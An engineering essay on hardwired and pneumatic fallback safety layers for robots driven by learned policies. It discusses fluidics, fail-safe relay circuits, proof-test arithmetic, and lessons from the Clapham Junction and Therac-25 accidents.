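Fluidic elements use the behaviour of the air stream in place of a valve. In a wall-attachment element, a nozzle blows a jet into a chamber that splits into two outlet channels. The jet drags along the air beside it. On the side nearer a wall, fresh air cannot easily replace the air carried off, so the pressure falls and the jet bends until it clings to the wall, which is called the Coanda effect. Weathers (1972), in *NASA Contributions to Fluidic Systems*, describes how a small control jet switches the main jet by blowing air into the low-pressure pocket between the main jet and the wall. The pressure there rises, and the main jet detaches, crosses the chamber and clings to the opposite wall, where it stays after the control jet stops.

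The element is therefore a one-bit memory, but unlike a spool it loses its bit when the air supply fails. In a symmetrical chamber, the jet may attach to either wall when the air returns. A designer can shape the chamber so that the jet always returns to the same wall, and the element then performs OR at one outlet and NOR at the other. (NOR means that the output is on only when all inputs are off.)

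The turbulence amplifier produces NOR in another way. A smooth, narrow jet crosses a gap and enters a receiving tube. A puff from any control tube at the side makes the jet turbulent, so it spreads out and little of it reaches the receiver. Since any logic function can be built from NOR gates alone, a manufacturer could make one part in bulk. Pitney-Bowes sold counters and timers built from stacked boards, each with 26 identical NOR gates. The only moving parts in these counters and timers were the tiny pistons that formed the digits on the display.

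### Speed, air supply and dirt

Fluidic elements could be fast. Weathers gives a switching time of 0.1 milliseconds or less for the edgetone amplifier, compared with 5 to 20 milliseconds for a typical relay. In the early 1960s, Electronic Design's *Pneumatic Logic Devices Pushed* reported that 10,000 to 100,000 cycles per second looked feasible. Joyce (1983), in *Fluidics*, gives 100 to 1,000 cycles per second for a later amplifier that used smooth flow. He describes fluidics as much slower than electronics but faster than conventional pneumatic valves.

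The tubing usually adds more delay than the logic elements. A pressure signal cannot travel faster than sound, and Time's *Taking a Fluid Approach* listed this limit as a disadvantage of fluidics compared with electronic computers. At 343 metres per second, a signal needs 3 milliseconds to cover 1 metre and 29 milliseconds to cover 10 metres. The tube must then fill. A 10-metre tube with a 4-millimetre bore holds 0.126 litres, and raising its pressure by one atmosphere takes another 0.126 litres of air, measured at atmospheric pressure. A valve that supplies 20 litres a minute would need about 0.4 seconds to deliver that air, and a robot hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel 40 centimetres in that time. A 1-metre tube would fill in about 0.04 seconds, close to the delay of three relays in a row. Pneumatic logic in a fallback layer would therefore have to sit on the robot, close to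 the brakes or cylinders.

Moving-part elements use air mainly when they switch, but fluidic elements and flapper-nozzle controllers use it continuously because they work only while a jet is flowing. A jet of half a square millimetre at 50 metres per second uses 1.5 litres a minute, so a hundred jets would use 150 litres a minute, roughly the output of a small workshop compressor. NASA flew a fluidic autopilot in a light aircraft for a year, and Weathers reports that it used too much power to be economical. Joyce expected the smooth-flow elements to cut consumption to a tenth or less.

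Weathers reports that industrial users found it seldom worthwhile to install a compressed air supply solely for a fluidic control system. This counts against air logic on the kitchen arm, whose motors and brakes are electric. The case is better for a robot with air-powered muscles, because it already carries or receives compressed air.

Dirt was a problem for pneumatic control from the start. Bristol first designed his flapper-nozzle circuit to work by suction, but it drew dust into its narrow tubes, so Foxboro changed to positive pressure. Haertel calls clean air the most important requirement of a fluidic circuit and says it was almost unknown outside laboratories in the mid-1960s. Compressed air also carries water vapour, which condenses as the air cools and can block a passage or freeze in it, so a pneumatic panel needs a dryer as well as a filter. Smaller channels used less air but were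 more likely to block. Customers were reluctant to throw away a contaminated circuit block that had cost $100 or $200, and one manufacturer came to prefer $10 to $25 modules that a technician could remove and clean. Haertel considered moving-part logic suitable for wet and dirty places.

Fluidics proved durable where the air was clean enough or the channels wide enough. Joyce describes a jet-switching valve that a paper mill installed in 1964 to control the level of liquid in a tank. It was still working when he wrote, and had needed only occasional cleaning to remove pulp. He also reports a mean time to failure above 600,000 hours for the fluidic controls that limited speed and torque in the DC-10's thrust reversers. That figure came from about 5.5 million hours of operation, which implies around nine failures. The complete DC-10 thrust reversers ran for 9,510 hours between unscheduled removals,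 compared with 4,035 on the Boeing 747 and 3,742 on the Lockheed L-1011, both of which had conventional pneumatic controls. This comparison is limited evidence for fluidics because the thrust reversers themselves also differed, and Joyce worked at the laboratory that had invented fluidics. Like the General Motors counts for relays, the figures do not separate safe failures from dangerous ones.

### Where air logic survived

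Cheap electronics took most of air logic's market in the 1970s. Bud Trinkel, who taught fluid power, recalled in *Is Air Logic a Lost Art?* that the PLC arrived just as manufacturers finally had air-logic parts small enough to be practical.

Air logic stayed in use where electricity was dangerous. Its elements have no contacts to spark, so they need no explosion-proof enclosure near explosives or solvent vapour. Weathers lists fluidic systems that weighed explosives and one that controlled the machining and assembly of live mortar rounds. Medical respirators also used air logic, because oxygen-rich air makes an electrical spark more dangerous and hospitals already have a supply of compressed gas. Machine Design's *How to avoid electrical hazards with air logic* describes a newer example, a control box for resin-moulding machines that counts out each injection with valves and contains no electronics.

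Other uses of fluidics had more to do with price and convenience. Joyce counted over 100,000 fluidic controllers in the air-conditioning systems of large buildings, and most new American cars of the early 1980s had a fluidic nozzle that swept washer fluid across the windscreen.

Industry kept air logic mainly for use in explosive atmospheres. That reason does not apply to most robots that would run a learned policy, because a setting such as a kitchen is not explosive and the policy already needs cameras, processors and usually electric motors.

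### Soft robots that run on air alone

Researchers who build soft robots have become interested in pneumatic circuits again. These robots are made of rubber, fabric or plastic sheet and move when air inflates parts of them. Ordinary solenoid valves are rigid and bulky, and each needs both a wire and a tube. Logic that also ran on air could be part of the soft body.

In *Electronics-Free Pneumatic Logic Circuits for Localized Feedback Control of Multi-Actuator Soft Robots*, Xu and Pérez-Arancibia (2020) built a crawler with two inflatable feet and an inflatable torso. Its valves are folded plastic tubes attached to the skin. As one part of the body stretches, it bends or straightens a tube, which blocks or opens the air flow to another part. Three of these valves took the robot through a repeating six-state gait with no electronics or external clock. The gait depends on how far each part has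 inflated, but the crawler has no sensor for obstacles.

*Soft Fluidic Sheet Transistor for Soft Robotic System Enabling Fluid Logic Operations* (Origane, Cho and Tsukagoshi, 2025) describes a valve that comes closer to doing what a fallback layer would have to do. The valve consists of four layers of urethane sheet, heat-pressed so that unbonded areas form air channels. Pressure in a control chamber buckles the main channel and closes it, which makes the valve a NOT element. A control pressure of about half the main pressure was enough to do this. In a typical test, the channel closed fully at a control pressure of about 30 kilopascals and did not reopen until that pressure had fallen to about 10. The researchers also made NAND and NOR gates and a four-valve memory, and found that a gate needs its own vent, or trapped air keeps the valve shut.

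The researchers connected the memory to two inflatable actuators and to two bent silicone tubes that served as feelers. When the left feeler touched an obstacle, it kinked and cut off its air flow, which switched the memory and turned the device to the right within half a second. The device held that position until the right feeler touched something. A single pipe supplied all the air. The researchers moved the device along by hand, so the experiment did not test whether it could have stopped itself in time. It does show that a robot can sense a hazard by touch, apply logic and move in response without a computer.

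### An error detector made of 21 valves

In *Error detection using pneumatic logic*, Hoang, Shehada and colleagues (2024) used air logic to monitor a model of a medical device that squeezes a patient's leg to prevent blood clots. Three bellows surround a simulated leg. A computer uses three solenoid valves to connect each bellows either to a vacuum, which contracts it, or to the atmosphere, which lets it relax. Vacuum counts as 1 and atmospheric pressure as 0.

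The detector performs a parity check, an old method for catching errors in computer data. XOR, or exclusive OR, gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Applied in turn to several bits, it gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The computer works out this parity bit, $p$, from the three commands and sends it to the detector through a fourth air line. The detector reads the pressures $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ in the lines to the bellows and computes

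$$E = b_1 \oplus b_2 \oplus b_3 \oplus p,$$

where $\oplus$ means XOR. If the lines match the commands, $E$ is 0. If one line is wrong, $E$ is 1 and a whistle blows.

The formula needs three XOR gates. Each gate contains six membrane valves, and three more valves release trapped vacuum between checks, for a total of 21. In each valve, a silicone membrane rests against a gap in a channel. A vacuum on the membrane's other side pulls it away so that air can pass. The circuit is a sheet of silicone between two engraved acrylic plates, and its materials cost $0.93.

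Hoang and colleagues applied all 16 combinations of the four inputs. The output stayed at or near atmospheric pressure in the eight with correct parity and went to vacuum in all eight with wrong parity. They then ran the leg device for several minutes, and the whistle stayed silent. After they punctured the second bellows with a knife, the computer's next attempt to contract it drew air in through the hole, the line read 0 instead of 1, and the whistle blew.

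Each check takes about one second, and the reset takes about five more. To let the device run faster, the researchers also tried alternating 22.5 seconds of unchecked running with a 39-second checking phase. When they cut a tube during the running phase, the whistle blew 45 seconds later. That delay is acceptable for a leaking leg cuff but far too slow for a moving robot arm.

Parity misses any fault that changes two lines at once, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge. A more serious limitation for a fallback layer is that the computer supplies the expected parity. The first two cases in this table come from the experiment, and the other two follow from the formula.

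| Case | Commands | Pressures $b_1 b_2 b_3$ | Expected parity $p$ | Whistle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second bellows contracts normally | 010 | 010 | 1 | silent |
| Second bellows punctured | 010 | 000 | 1 | blows |
| Two bellows leak together | 110 | 000 | 0 | silent |
| Program wrongly contracts two bellows | 110 | 110 | 0 | silent |

In the last case the program issues wrong commands but calculates the parity from those same commands, so the detector finds no error. It can only check whether the air lines match the computer's commands, not whether the commands are correct. The computer also operates the three valves that power the detector and the two that reset it. If the program crashed with the power valves shut, the detector would stop working and the whistle would not sound. The 21 valves contain no software, but a software fault can still affect the detector's inputs and power, so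 the detector does not meet the second premise, isolation.

For the leg device, a designer could remove part of this dependence. The correct sequence contracts exactly one bellows at a time, so the expected parity is always 1 during a check, and a permanent connection to the vacuum supply could provide it. The detector would then catch a program that contracted two bellows at once, but not one that contracted all three. A pneumatic timer might take over the power and reset signals. This works because the designer knows the leg device's correct sequence in advance. If a policy moves an arm differently every time, the designer can't hardwire the expected parity. A hardwired detector on that arm would have to test for something that is dangerous during any motion, such as excessive speed or unexpected contact.

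## How hardwired circuits turn their own faults into stops

Any hardwired detector on a robot arm will eventually break. Premise one is that most such faults will stop the robot and few will leave it running without protection. The press circuit only partly met this standard, because a short across the guard switch let the press run with the guard open.

Engineers call a design fail-safe if its faults put the machine into its safe state. The term is only precise when it comes with a list of faults, because no physical device ends up safe after every conceivable one. The standards body ASTM's definition covers only "normal and expected" failures, and *WK93066* (2024) proposes to remove that limit. Taken literally, the new definition would disqualify almost every real machine. Railway engineers use a more practical distinction, explained in Hidden's *Investigation into the Clapham Junction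 Railway Accident* (1989), between right-side failures, which leave the railway safe, and wrong-side failures, which leave it dangerous. In these terms, premise one is that nearly all failures of the fallback layer will be right-side failures.

A fail-safe device may still be unreliable. A relay that drops out for no reason every month is fail-safe if it stops the robot each time, but it is a nuisance. A relay can also work reliably for 30 years and not be fail-safe, because when it does fail it sticks in the "run" position. Fault-tolerant systems keep working after a fault, for example by following the majority of three channels. The kitchen arm can stop safely, so a fail-safe circuit is usually enough for it.

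### Stopping by weight or spring

The usual way to make a circuit fail-safe is de-energise to trip, in which the machine can run only while current or air pressure is present. American railway law calls this the closed circuit principle. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Principle, closed circuit* (1968), interrupting the circuit must put whatever it controls into "its most restrictive condition". The energy for the safe action must come from a source other than the supply, in practice a weight or a spring.

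Traditional railway signalling relays use the weight of the armature to open their contacts. Current in the coil lifts the armature and closes the contacts that allow a clear signal. When the current stops, the armature falls and opens them. Its weight can't fail the way a spring can, by cracking or losing tension. In many of these relays, one contact of each pair is made of carbon and silver, which does not readily weld to the metal contact opposite. The relay must stay upright and still, so it could sit in a cabinet beside the kitchen arm but not inside a humanoid that might fall over.

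In the kitchen arm's brakes, the springs press a friction plate against a disc on the motor shaft, and an electromagnet pulls the plate away while the robot runs. *Safety System*, part of a manual for ABB's industrial robots, describes a circuit with pairs of switches. If any of them opens, the motor contactors drop out and the brakes stop the arm. A broken cable or a dead power supply has the same effect.

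On an air-powered robot, the equivalent is a spring-return exhaust valve. Its three ports lead to the air supply, the cylinders and the open air. While a solenoid or a pressure signal holds the spool against a spring, the supply feeds the cylinders. When that force disappears, the spring pushes the spool back, which shuts off the supply and vents the cylinders. The two-ended spool valve used as a memory in pneumatic logic would be a bad choice here, because it stays in its last position when the air fails.

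### Faults that keep the machine running

A de-energise-to-trip circuit stops the robot if power is lost, a wire breaks, a coil burns out or a tube leaks. It does not help if a part jams or current flows where it shouldn't.

- An arc can melt the surfaces of two contacts, which then weld together. The coil loses its current but the contacts stay closed.
- Dirt or dried lubricant can hold a spool in place with more force than the return spring can supply.
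- Damaged insulation can let two wires touch, so that current flows around an open switch.
- An installer can connect a wire to the wrong terminal, or leave an old one in place.

A relay needs less current to hold its armature in place than to pull it in, because the gap between armature and core is smaller once the armature has moved. A stray current too weak to start a machine may therefore keep it running. For most railway safety circuits, the Code of Federal Regulations requires any stray current through earth connections to stay below 75% of the value that would hold a safety device in its permissive state.

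Designers cannot prevent all of these faults, so they arrange the circuit such that one fault does not remove the protection and the machine cannot restart until someone repairs the fault. In an ordinary relay, each contact sits on its own flexible strip, so one can weld while the others move normally. To make a weld detectable, designers use a force-guided relay, which joins the contacts with a rigid bar. According to IDEC's *What is a force-guided relay?*, if a normally open contact welds, the bar keeps the normally closed contact open. IEC's *Electromechanical elementary relays* sets a minimum gap of 0.5 millimetres for that open contact. The weld remains, but the rest of the circuit can detect it because a contact that should have closed is still open.

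### Inside a safety relay

People often call a force-guided relay a safety relay, but Phoenix Contact's *Force-guided relay* points out that this is a mistake. A safety relay is a complete device, and force-guided relays are components inside it. A classic design contains three, $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$. The emergency-stop button has two separate normally closed contacts, $A$ and $B$, one for each channel. With $P$ for the reset button and $M$ for power to the motor contactors and brakes, the circuit is

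$$K_3 = P\,\bar K_1\,\bar K_2, \qquad K_1 = A\,(K_3 + K_1), \qquad K_2 = B\,(K_3 + K_2), \qquad M = K_1\,K_2\,\bar K_3.$$

A start goes as follows.

1. The operator presses reset. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are both out, so their normally closed contacts pass current and $K_3$ pulls in.
2. Contacts of $K_3$ energise $K_1$ and $K_2$, which then hold themselves in.
3. $K_1$ and $K_2$ open the circuit to $K_3$. A capacitor keeps $K_3$ in for a moment longer, in case one of the two is slower than the other.
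4. $K_3$ drops out, its normally closed contact completes the output circuit, and the motors get power.

Pressing the emergency stop opens $A$ and $B$, so $K_1$ and $K_2$ drop out. Either one alone is enough to cut the power. Releasing the button does not restart the robot, because $K_3$ is out. The table shows what happens after a single fault.

| Fault | Effect on stopping | Effect on the next start |
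|---|---|---|
| Wire to $A$ breaks | Robot stops at once | $K_1$ cannot pull in, so no power |
| Output contact of $K_1$ welds | $K_2$ still stops the robot | Bar holds $K_1$'s other contact open, so $K_3$ cannot pull in |
| Short across $A$ | $K_2$ still stops the robot | $K_1$ is still in, so $K_3$ cannot pull in |
| Contact of $K_3$ welds during a start | Motors never get power | Same |

If an operator switches the supply off and on again while the short across $A$ is still present, $K_1$ drops out, the reset works, and the robot runs with only one good channel. A welded contact would still block the reset. Many safety relays also feed the two channels from opposite sides of the supply. If a wire from one channel touches a wire from the other, the supply short-circuits, a fuse blows and both relays drop out.

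The same method can also cover the contactors outside the box. The designer puts two of them in series in the motor supply and wires a normally closed contact of each into the circuit for $K_3$. If one contactor welds, the other still cuts the power, and the robot will not restart. An air-powered robot can use a similar arrangement of two exhaust valves, with a position switch on each spool.

All this depends on someone pressing the button. If $K_1$ welds in March and nobody uses the stop until November, $K_2$ is the only protection for eight months. If $K_2$ welds as well during that time, the stop no longer works. Two channels greatly reduce the risk, but a single cause can disable both, and a later calculation has to allow for that.

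### The arithmetic of hidden faults

A single relay that has welded shut looks like a healthy one until it has to open. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous faults that go undetected. A relay that drops out does not count towards $\lambda$, and neither does a fault that the circuit reveals. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that a system detects. If dangerous faults occur ten times per million hours and coverage is 90%, $\lambda$ is one per million hours. *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026) estimates coverage of 96% and 93% for the two channels of an emergency stop that the pair built from two different processors.

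Suppose a technician tests the relay every $T$ hours and repairs any fault. The chance that it has failed by time $t$ after a test is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, or about $\lambda t$ when that number is small. Averaging over the interval gives the probability of failure on demand, or PFD:

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

The factor of one half appears because a fault is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, so it lasts half the interval on average. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the result is also the average fraction of time the protection is not working.

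For $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ per hour, the results are:

| Proof test | $T$ (hours) | PFD | Demands that fail | Unprotected time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,760 | 0.0044 | 1 in 228 | 38 hours |
| Monthly | 730 | 0.00037 | 1 in 2,740 | 3 hours |

Testing twelve times as often makes the relay twelve times less likely to fail on demand, without any change to the hardware. That assumes the test finds every hidden fault, which the Automation.com article *Safety* calls rarely true. If each test finds only 90% of them and the rest remain for a service life of 20 years, the PFD with yearly testing is

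$$0.9 \times \frac{10^{-6}\times 8{,}760}{2} + 0.1 \times \frac{10^{-6}\times 175{,}200}{2} \approx 0.0127.$$

Monthly testing then lowers it only to 0.0091, because most of the risk now comes from faults that the test can't detect. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), shows the same limit for a shut-off valve, using invented failure rates. A full test every four years gives a PFD of 0.032. Adding a quick movement test every three months, which would reveal a stuck valve or a solenoid that fails to vent, lowers the PFD to 0.015. Even an hourly movement test could not lower it below 0.014.

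The formula also assumes that demands are rare. HSE limits it to systems with at most one demand a year, and advises that demands should be much less frequent than tests. A fallback layer under an unreliable policy might trip every week. A hidden fault would then last only until the next demand, which would fail, and someone would presumably notice. There would be about as many failed demands as faults, or about one in 114 years at the assumed rate. Multiplying 52 demands a year by a PFD of 0.0044 would wrongly give one failure every four or five years.

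Robot manufacturers usually quote dangerous failures per hour. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives $2.87\times10^{-8}$ for the emergency stop on the company's arms, or about one dangerous failure in 4,000 years of operation. For the protective stop, which responds to devices such as light curtains and pressure mats, it gives $1.78\times10^{-7}$, or about one in 640 years.

In the earlier formula, raising $q$ from the invented 0.001 to 0.0044 lowers the share of demands on which the fallback prevents harm only from 0.450 to 0.448. But $\lambda$ covers components that wear out or break, not circuits wired incorrectly.

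### Clapham Junction

On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in south London and then struck a third. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. The signal behind the stationary train should have been red, but it allowed the moving train to proceed. The relays controlling that signal followed the de-energise-to-trip principle throughout.

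Two track circuits were supposed to control it. One, DL, covered the track just beyond the signal, and the other, DM, covered the next section. The signal could show anything other than red only while a relay $H$ had current, and the new wiring fed $H$ through a contact on each track relay:

$$H = DM \cdot DL.$$

Before the alterations, a wire had run directly from the DM relay to the fuse for this circuit, without passing through DL. On Sunday 27 November, a senior technician, Brian Hemingway, fitted the new wires but left the old one attached to the fuse. He disconnected its other end from the DM relay and pushed it aside, without shortening it, taping it or tying it back. Two weeks later he replaced the relay next to DM. The work disturbed the old wire, and its bare end sprang back against its former terminal. Current could now flow around the DL contact, so the circuit had become

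$$H = DM\,(DL + 1) = DM.$$

A train on the first section no longer turned the signal red. Trains ran through the early morning without an accident because they were far enough apart. Then a driver saw the signal change to red just in front of him, and he stopped at the next signal to telephone the signalman. While his train stood on DL, the signal behind it showed yellow.

The DL relay had worked. When engineers reached the relay room later that morning, they saw through its glass case that it had dropped out, as it should with a train on the track. They also found two wires on a fuse terminal where the diagram showed one. Each time a supervisor pushed the loose wire off the DM relay, the voltage to the signal disappeared. Hidden, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the design and age of the relays "had nothing whatever to do with" the accident.

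He directed his criticism at how British Rail installed and tested its wiring. Hemingway had left old wires uncut for years, and other technicians did the same. His supervisor spent 27 November working outside on the track and never entered the relay room. A written instruction required an independent wire count, in which a second person compares the number of wires on each terminal with the diagram. A count would have revealed the extra wire on the fuse, but nobody did one. The engineer in charge of testing checked only that the equipment worked, and he admitted to the inquiry that such a test could not ensure safety. Tiredness may also have affected the department's standards. In the 13 weeks before the accident, 28% of the workforce had worked seven days every week, although Hemingway did not blame fatigue for his own mistakes.

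Defenders of relay logic can fairly reply that the defect lay in installation and testing, not in the relay. But premise one is about the circuit as it stands in the machine, so this reply only partly defends it. In hardwired logic the wiring serves as the program, and a wrong wire is equivalent to a software bug. De-energise to trip gives no protection against this fault, because the stray wire supplied the current that the circuit used to indicate an empty track.

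Better procedures have not eliminated such mistakes either. *Summary of learning* (2023), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), counts six incidents in which people misapplied the design standards or testing processes that followed Clapham. At London Waterloo in 2017, staff added temporary wiring for a test and left it in place. The signalling system no longer controlled one set of points, and a passenger train hit a stationary engineering train at low speed. Afterwards, RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018) warned that the industry might be forgetting what it had learned from Clapham. At Dalwhinnie in Scotland in 2021, a train derailed because of unwanted connections that had been in a replacement point machine for nine months.

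A robot's fallback layer is more likely to be wired correctly than the Clapham relay room was, mainly because it is small. The Clapham room held racks of relays, each larger than a car battery, with brittle old wiring that technicians were reluctant to disturb. A modern safety relay comes with its internal connections made and tested, so the installer has perhaps a dozen terminals to wire. A second person could check those against the drawing in a few minutes.

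The designer can also make a single stray wire less dangerous. At Clapham, a second contact of the DL relay in the return wire would have cut the current to $H$ even with the old wire touching its terminal. On the kitchen arm, separate feeds to the two motor contactors would give similar protection, since a stray wire to one coil would not stop the other contactor from dropping out.

Repairs are more likely to cause trouble. A technician looking for a fault may bridge the emergency-stop contacts with a short piece of wire and forget to remove it, much as the staff at Waterloo did with their test wiring. Pressing the stop button afterwards would reveal a connected bridge but not a loose wire still a few millimetres from its terminal, as the old one at Clapham was on the day of the test, so someone also has to count the wires.

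## Isolation from software faults, and what would break it in a robot

The stray wire at Clapham Junction let a train past a signal that should have been red, and no software was involved. The second premise of the case for hardwired logic is isolation, meaning that a fault in the learned policy or its computer cannot reach the fallback layer. Using relays does not guarantee this, even though they contain no software. If the policy's computer supplies the current to a relay's coil, a software fault can keep the relay pulled in.

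A robot's fallback layer could lose its isolation from software faults in six likely ways. The policy and the fallback may share a sensor, a power supply or an actuator (a motor, brake or cylinder). The computer may be able to change the fallback's settings, such as its speed limit. A technician may have fitted a bypass switch. People may also disable the fallback if the policy causes too many stops.

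### Two radiotherapy machines with the same bug

The best-known evidence that isolation matters comes from two radiation therapy machines used in the 1980s, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs their history from lawsuits, letters and government records. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, made the Therac-20 by adding a small computer to an older machine that could already run without one, and they kept that machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL later designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and left out much of this hardware because the program could make the same checks.

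The Therac-25 fired a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread a low-current beam over the treatment area. For deeper ones, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target that turned it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the high-current beam would fire with no target or filter in front of it.

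In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The program was setting the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds, and did not register the change. The turntable followed the corrected entry, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient should have received 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The patient died five months later. The same bug killed a second patient at the clinic that spring.

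The Therac-20 had this bug too, because AECL had reused some of its routines in the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it. This could happen three times a week and then not again for months. After the bug killed two people in Tyler, Texas, he experimented and found that certain sequences of edits triggered it on his machine. Each time, a separate circuit that monitored the beam's scanning had kept the beam off, so the bug had been only a nuisance.

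Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines massively overdosed six people. Leveson and Turner report no injuries from the related faults in the Therac-20.

### Three switches and a program

The Therac-25 had mechanical sensors on its turntable. Three microswitches corresponded to its three proper positions: electron, X-ray, and "field light," in which a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. The switches sent the computer a three-bit number, and the program determined whether the beam could turn on.

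After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty microswitch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. The company changed the switch codes so that one failed switch could no longer make the turntable's position ambiguous, and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended adding a potentiometer, a variable resistor that would measure the position independently of the computer, but AECL did not fit one at that time. Four of the six overdoses came after the switch change.

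The last of them, in Yakima, Washington, was caused by a different bug. The program checked the turntable only when a certain variable was not zero. To request the check, a set-up routine added 1 to this variable on every pass. But the variable was one byte long and could hold nothing higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check, which even perfect microswitches would not have prevented. The operator gave the "set" command on one of those passes, with the turntable still in the field-light position, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

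A mechanical sensor therefore isolates nothing if a program interprets its signal. With relays, the same switches could have acted on the beam directly. Let $E$ and $X$ be contacts that the turntable closes in its electron and X-ray positions. Let $H$ be a relay that pulls in when the electron gun is set to X-ray strength, as sensed at the gun and not taken from the computer's record of the treatment. The beam gets power only if

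$$B = E\,\bar H + X\,H.$$

$B$ would have been 0 at Tyler, because $E$ and $H$ were both 1, and at Yakima, because $E$ and $X$ were both 0. The circuit's designer would not have needed to know about either bug. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock to check the gun current, and AECL called the interlock redundant.

Such a circuit has to act before the beam starts. The Therac-25 took about 0.3 seconds to shut off a faulty beam. If the dose built up evenly over that time, a relay that reacted 15 milliseconds after the beam came on would have let through 1,250 of the 25,000 rads, about seven times the prescribed dose. After the Yakima accident, AECL added a hardware interlock on the turntable, the potentiometer, and a circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse.

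### How far the comparison goes

The two machines are close to a natural experiment because they shared a bug but had different protection. However, they also differed in other ways, such as the Therac-25's new type of accelerator, whereas the Therac-20 was built around a machine that hospitals had already used for years. Investigators linked specific bugs to only three of the six overdoses, the two at Tyler and the second at Yakima, and Borger's finding concerns only the Tyler bug. Leveson and Turner also blame AECL's failure to follow up early reports and its unrealistic risk estimates, and they warn against attributing any accident to a single cause.

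The absence of injuries on the Therac-20 is weaker evidence than it looks, because American hospitals then had no duty to report accidents with medical devices. A government study found that the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The blown fuses in Chicago are better evidence, because the bug occurred repeatedly on one machine and an independent circuit kept the beam off. They support premise two for a hazard that engineers already knew about and could detect with a simple circuit.

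Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that AECL's software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that the company mistook this reliability for safety. Developers of a robot with a learned policy could make the same mistake after it has successfully made tea tens of thousands of times.

### Closing the paths on the kitchen arm

The kitchen arm already has a sensor in each joint, so the cheapest fallback would get its speed readings from the arm's computer. If the program froze, it might keep reporting an old, low speed while the arm accelerated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that one outdated estimate of the robot's state can undermine both the planner and the safety filter. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) adds that a monitor has to assess whether the estimate is reliable enough to act on. A relay cannot judge this, so the designer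 should give it its own sensors, wired to the relays without passing through the computer. These could be a limit switch at the elbow and a centrifugal switch on a motor shaft, in which spinning weights open a contact above a set speed. Epson's *Safety and Installation*, a robot manual, also advises against relying on a door switch's own spring to open the contact, so the door should force it open.

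The policy will still affect these sensors by moving the arm, as it should. The designer has to prevent the policy from changing a reading without changing the motion the sensor is meant to measure. For example, the arm must not be able to knock a switch out of position.

If the relay circuit shares a power supply with the computer and that supply fails, a de-energise-to-trip circuit stops the arm. The danger in sharing is that a damaged output card in the computer could feed enough current into the relay circuit to keep a relay energised. The relay circuit should therefore have its own transformer and fuse, and no return wire in common with the computer. Any signal from the computer should go through a relay of its own, so that the two circuits have no electrical connection.

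Both layers act on the same motors, so the designer must choose carefully where the fallback connects. If the relay only sends a stop signal to the motor drives, stopping still depends on the drives' software. Contactors in the motor supply avoid that dependence. Another contact should interrupt every supply that can release the brakes, including any that the computer uses during maintenance. Capacitors in the drives can keep driving a motor briefly after the contactors open, so the brakes need enough force to overcome the motor.

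The fallback also has to cut power to equipment attached to the arm. The emergency stop on Epson's controller removes motor power but leaves external power supplies on, and according to the manual, a faulty output card may leave the controller unable to switch a device off. If the arm's computer also controls a kettle, the fallback needs a contact in the kettle's supply. The gripper may have to stay powered, since one that needs power to hold the cup would otherwise drop it.

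Adjustable settings are tempting because they make the robot more useful. A designer might let the computer raise the speed limit when nobody is near the arm, but a software fault could then raise it with a person in the next chair. The safe rule is to put any contact that the computer controls in series with the protective chain, never in parallel. If $C$ is 1 when the whole chain is closed and $U$ is the computer's contact, then

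$$M_{\text{series}} = C\,U, \qquad M_{\text{parallel}} = C + U.$$

If the fallback layer is wired in series with the computer, a computer fault can cause extra stops but cannot keep the motors running after a limit switch has opened. A parallel connection would allow the fault to keep them running. A technician should set the limits with a screw or cam under a cover that can only be removed with a tool, and the computer should have no connection to the reset button.

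Most robots need a bypass. For example, an arm that has tripped because its elbow went too far cannot move back while the elbow switch is open. Ten minutes of bypass a day adds up to about 61 hours a year, whereas hidden faults disable a relay tested yearly for about 38 hours a year. The designer can limit the harm with a spring-return key switch, which restores protection as soon as the technician lets go. A low-speed contact in series with the switch would let the arm move only slowly during bypass. Software should not be able to operate the switch.

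### People as a path

No wiring can fully isolate a machine from software faults, because operators act on what the software displays. On the Therac-25, a minor fault paused the treatment, and the operator could resume by pressing "P" for "proceed", up to five times. One therapist reported about 40 low-dose-rate faults on some days. At Hamilton, the machine stopped with the message "no dose", and the operator pressed "P", as was standard practice. She did this four times before the machine required a full reset. At Tyler, the beam saturated the dose sensors, so the display read 6 units out of 202 and the operator had every reason to think that the patient had received too little.

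Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to have the machine end treatment after a dose-rate fault. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. It did not make operators re-enter every setting after a fault in the dose-measuring system until its final plan, which came after all six overdoses.

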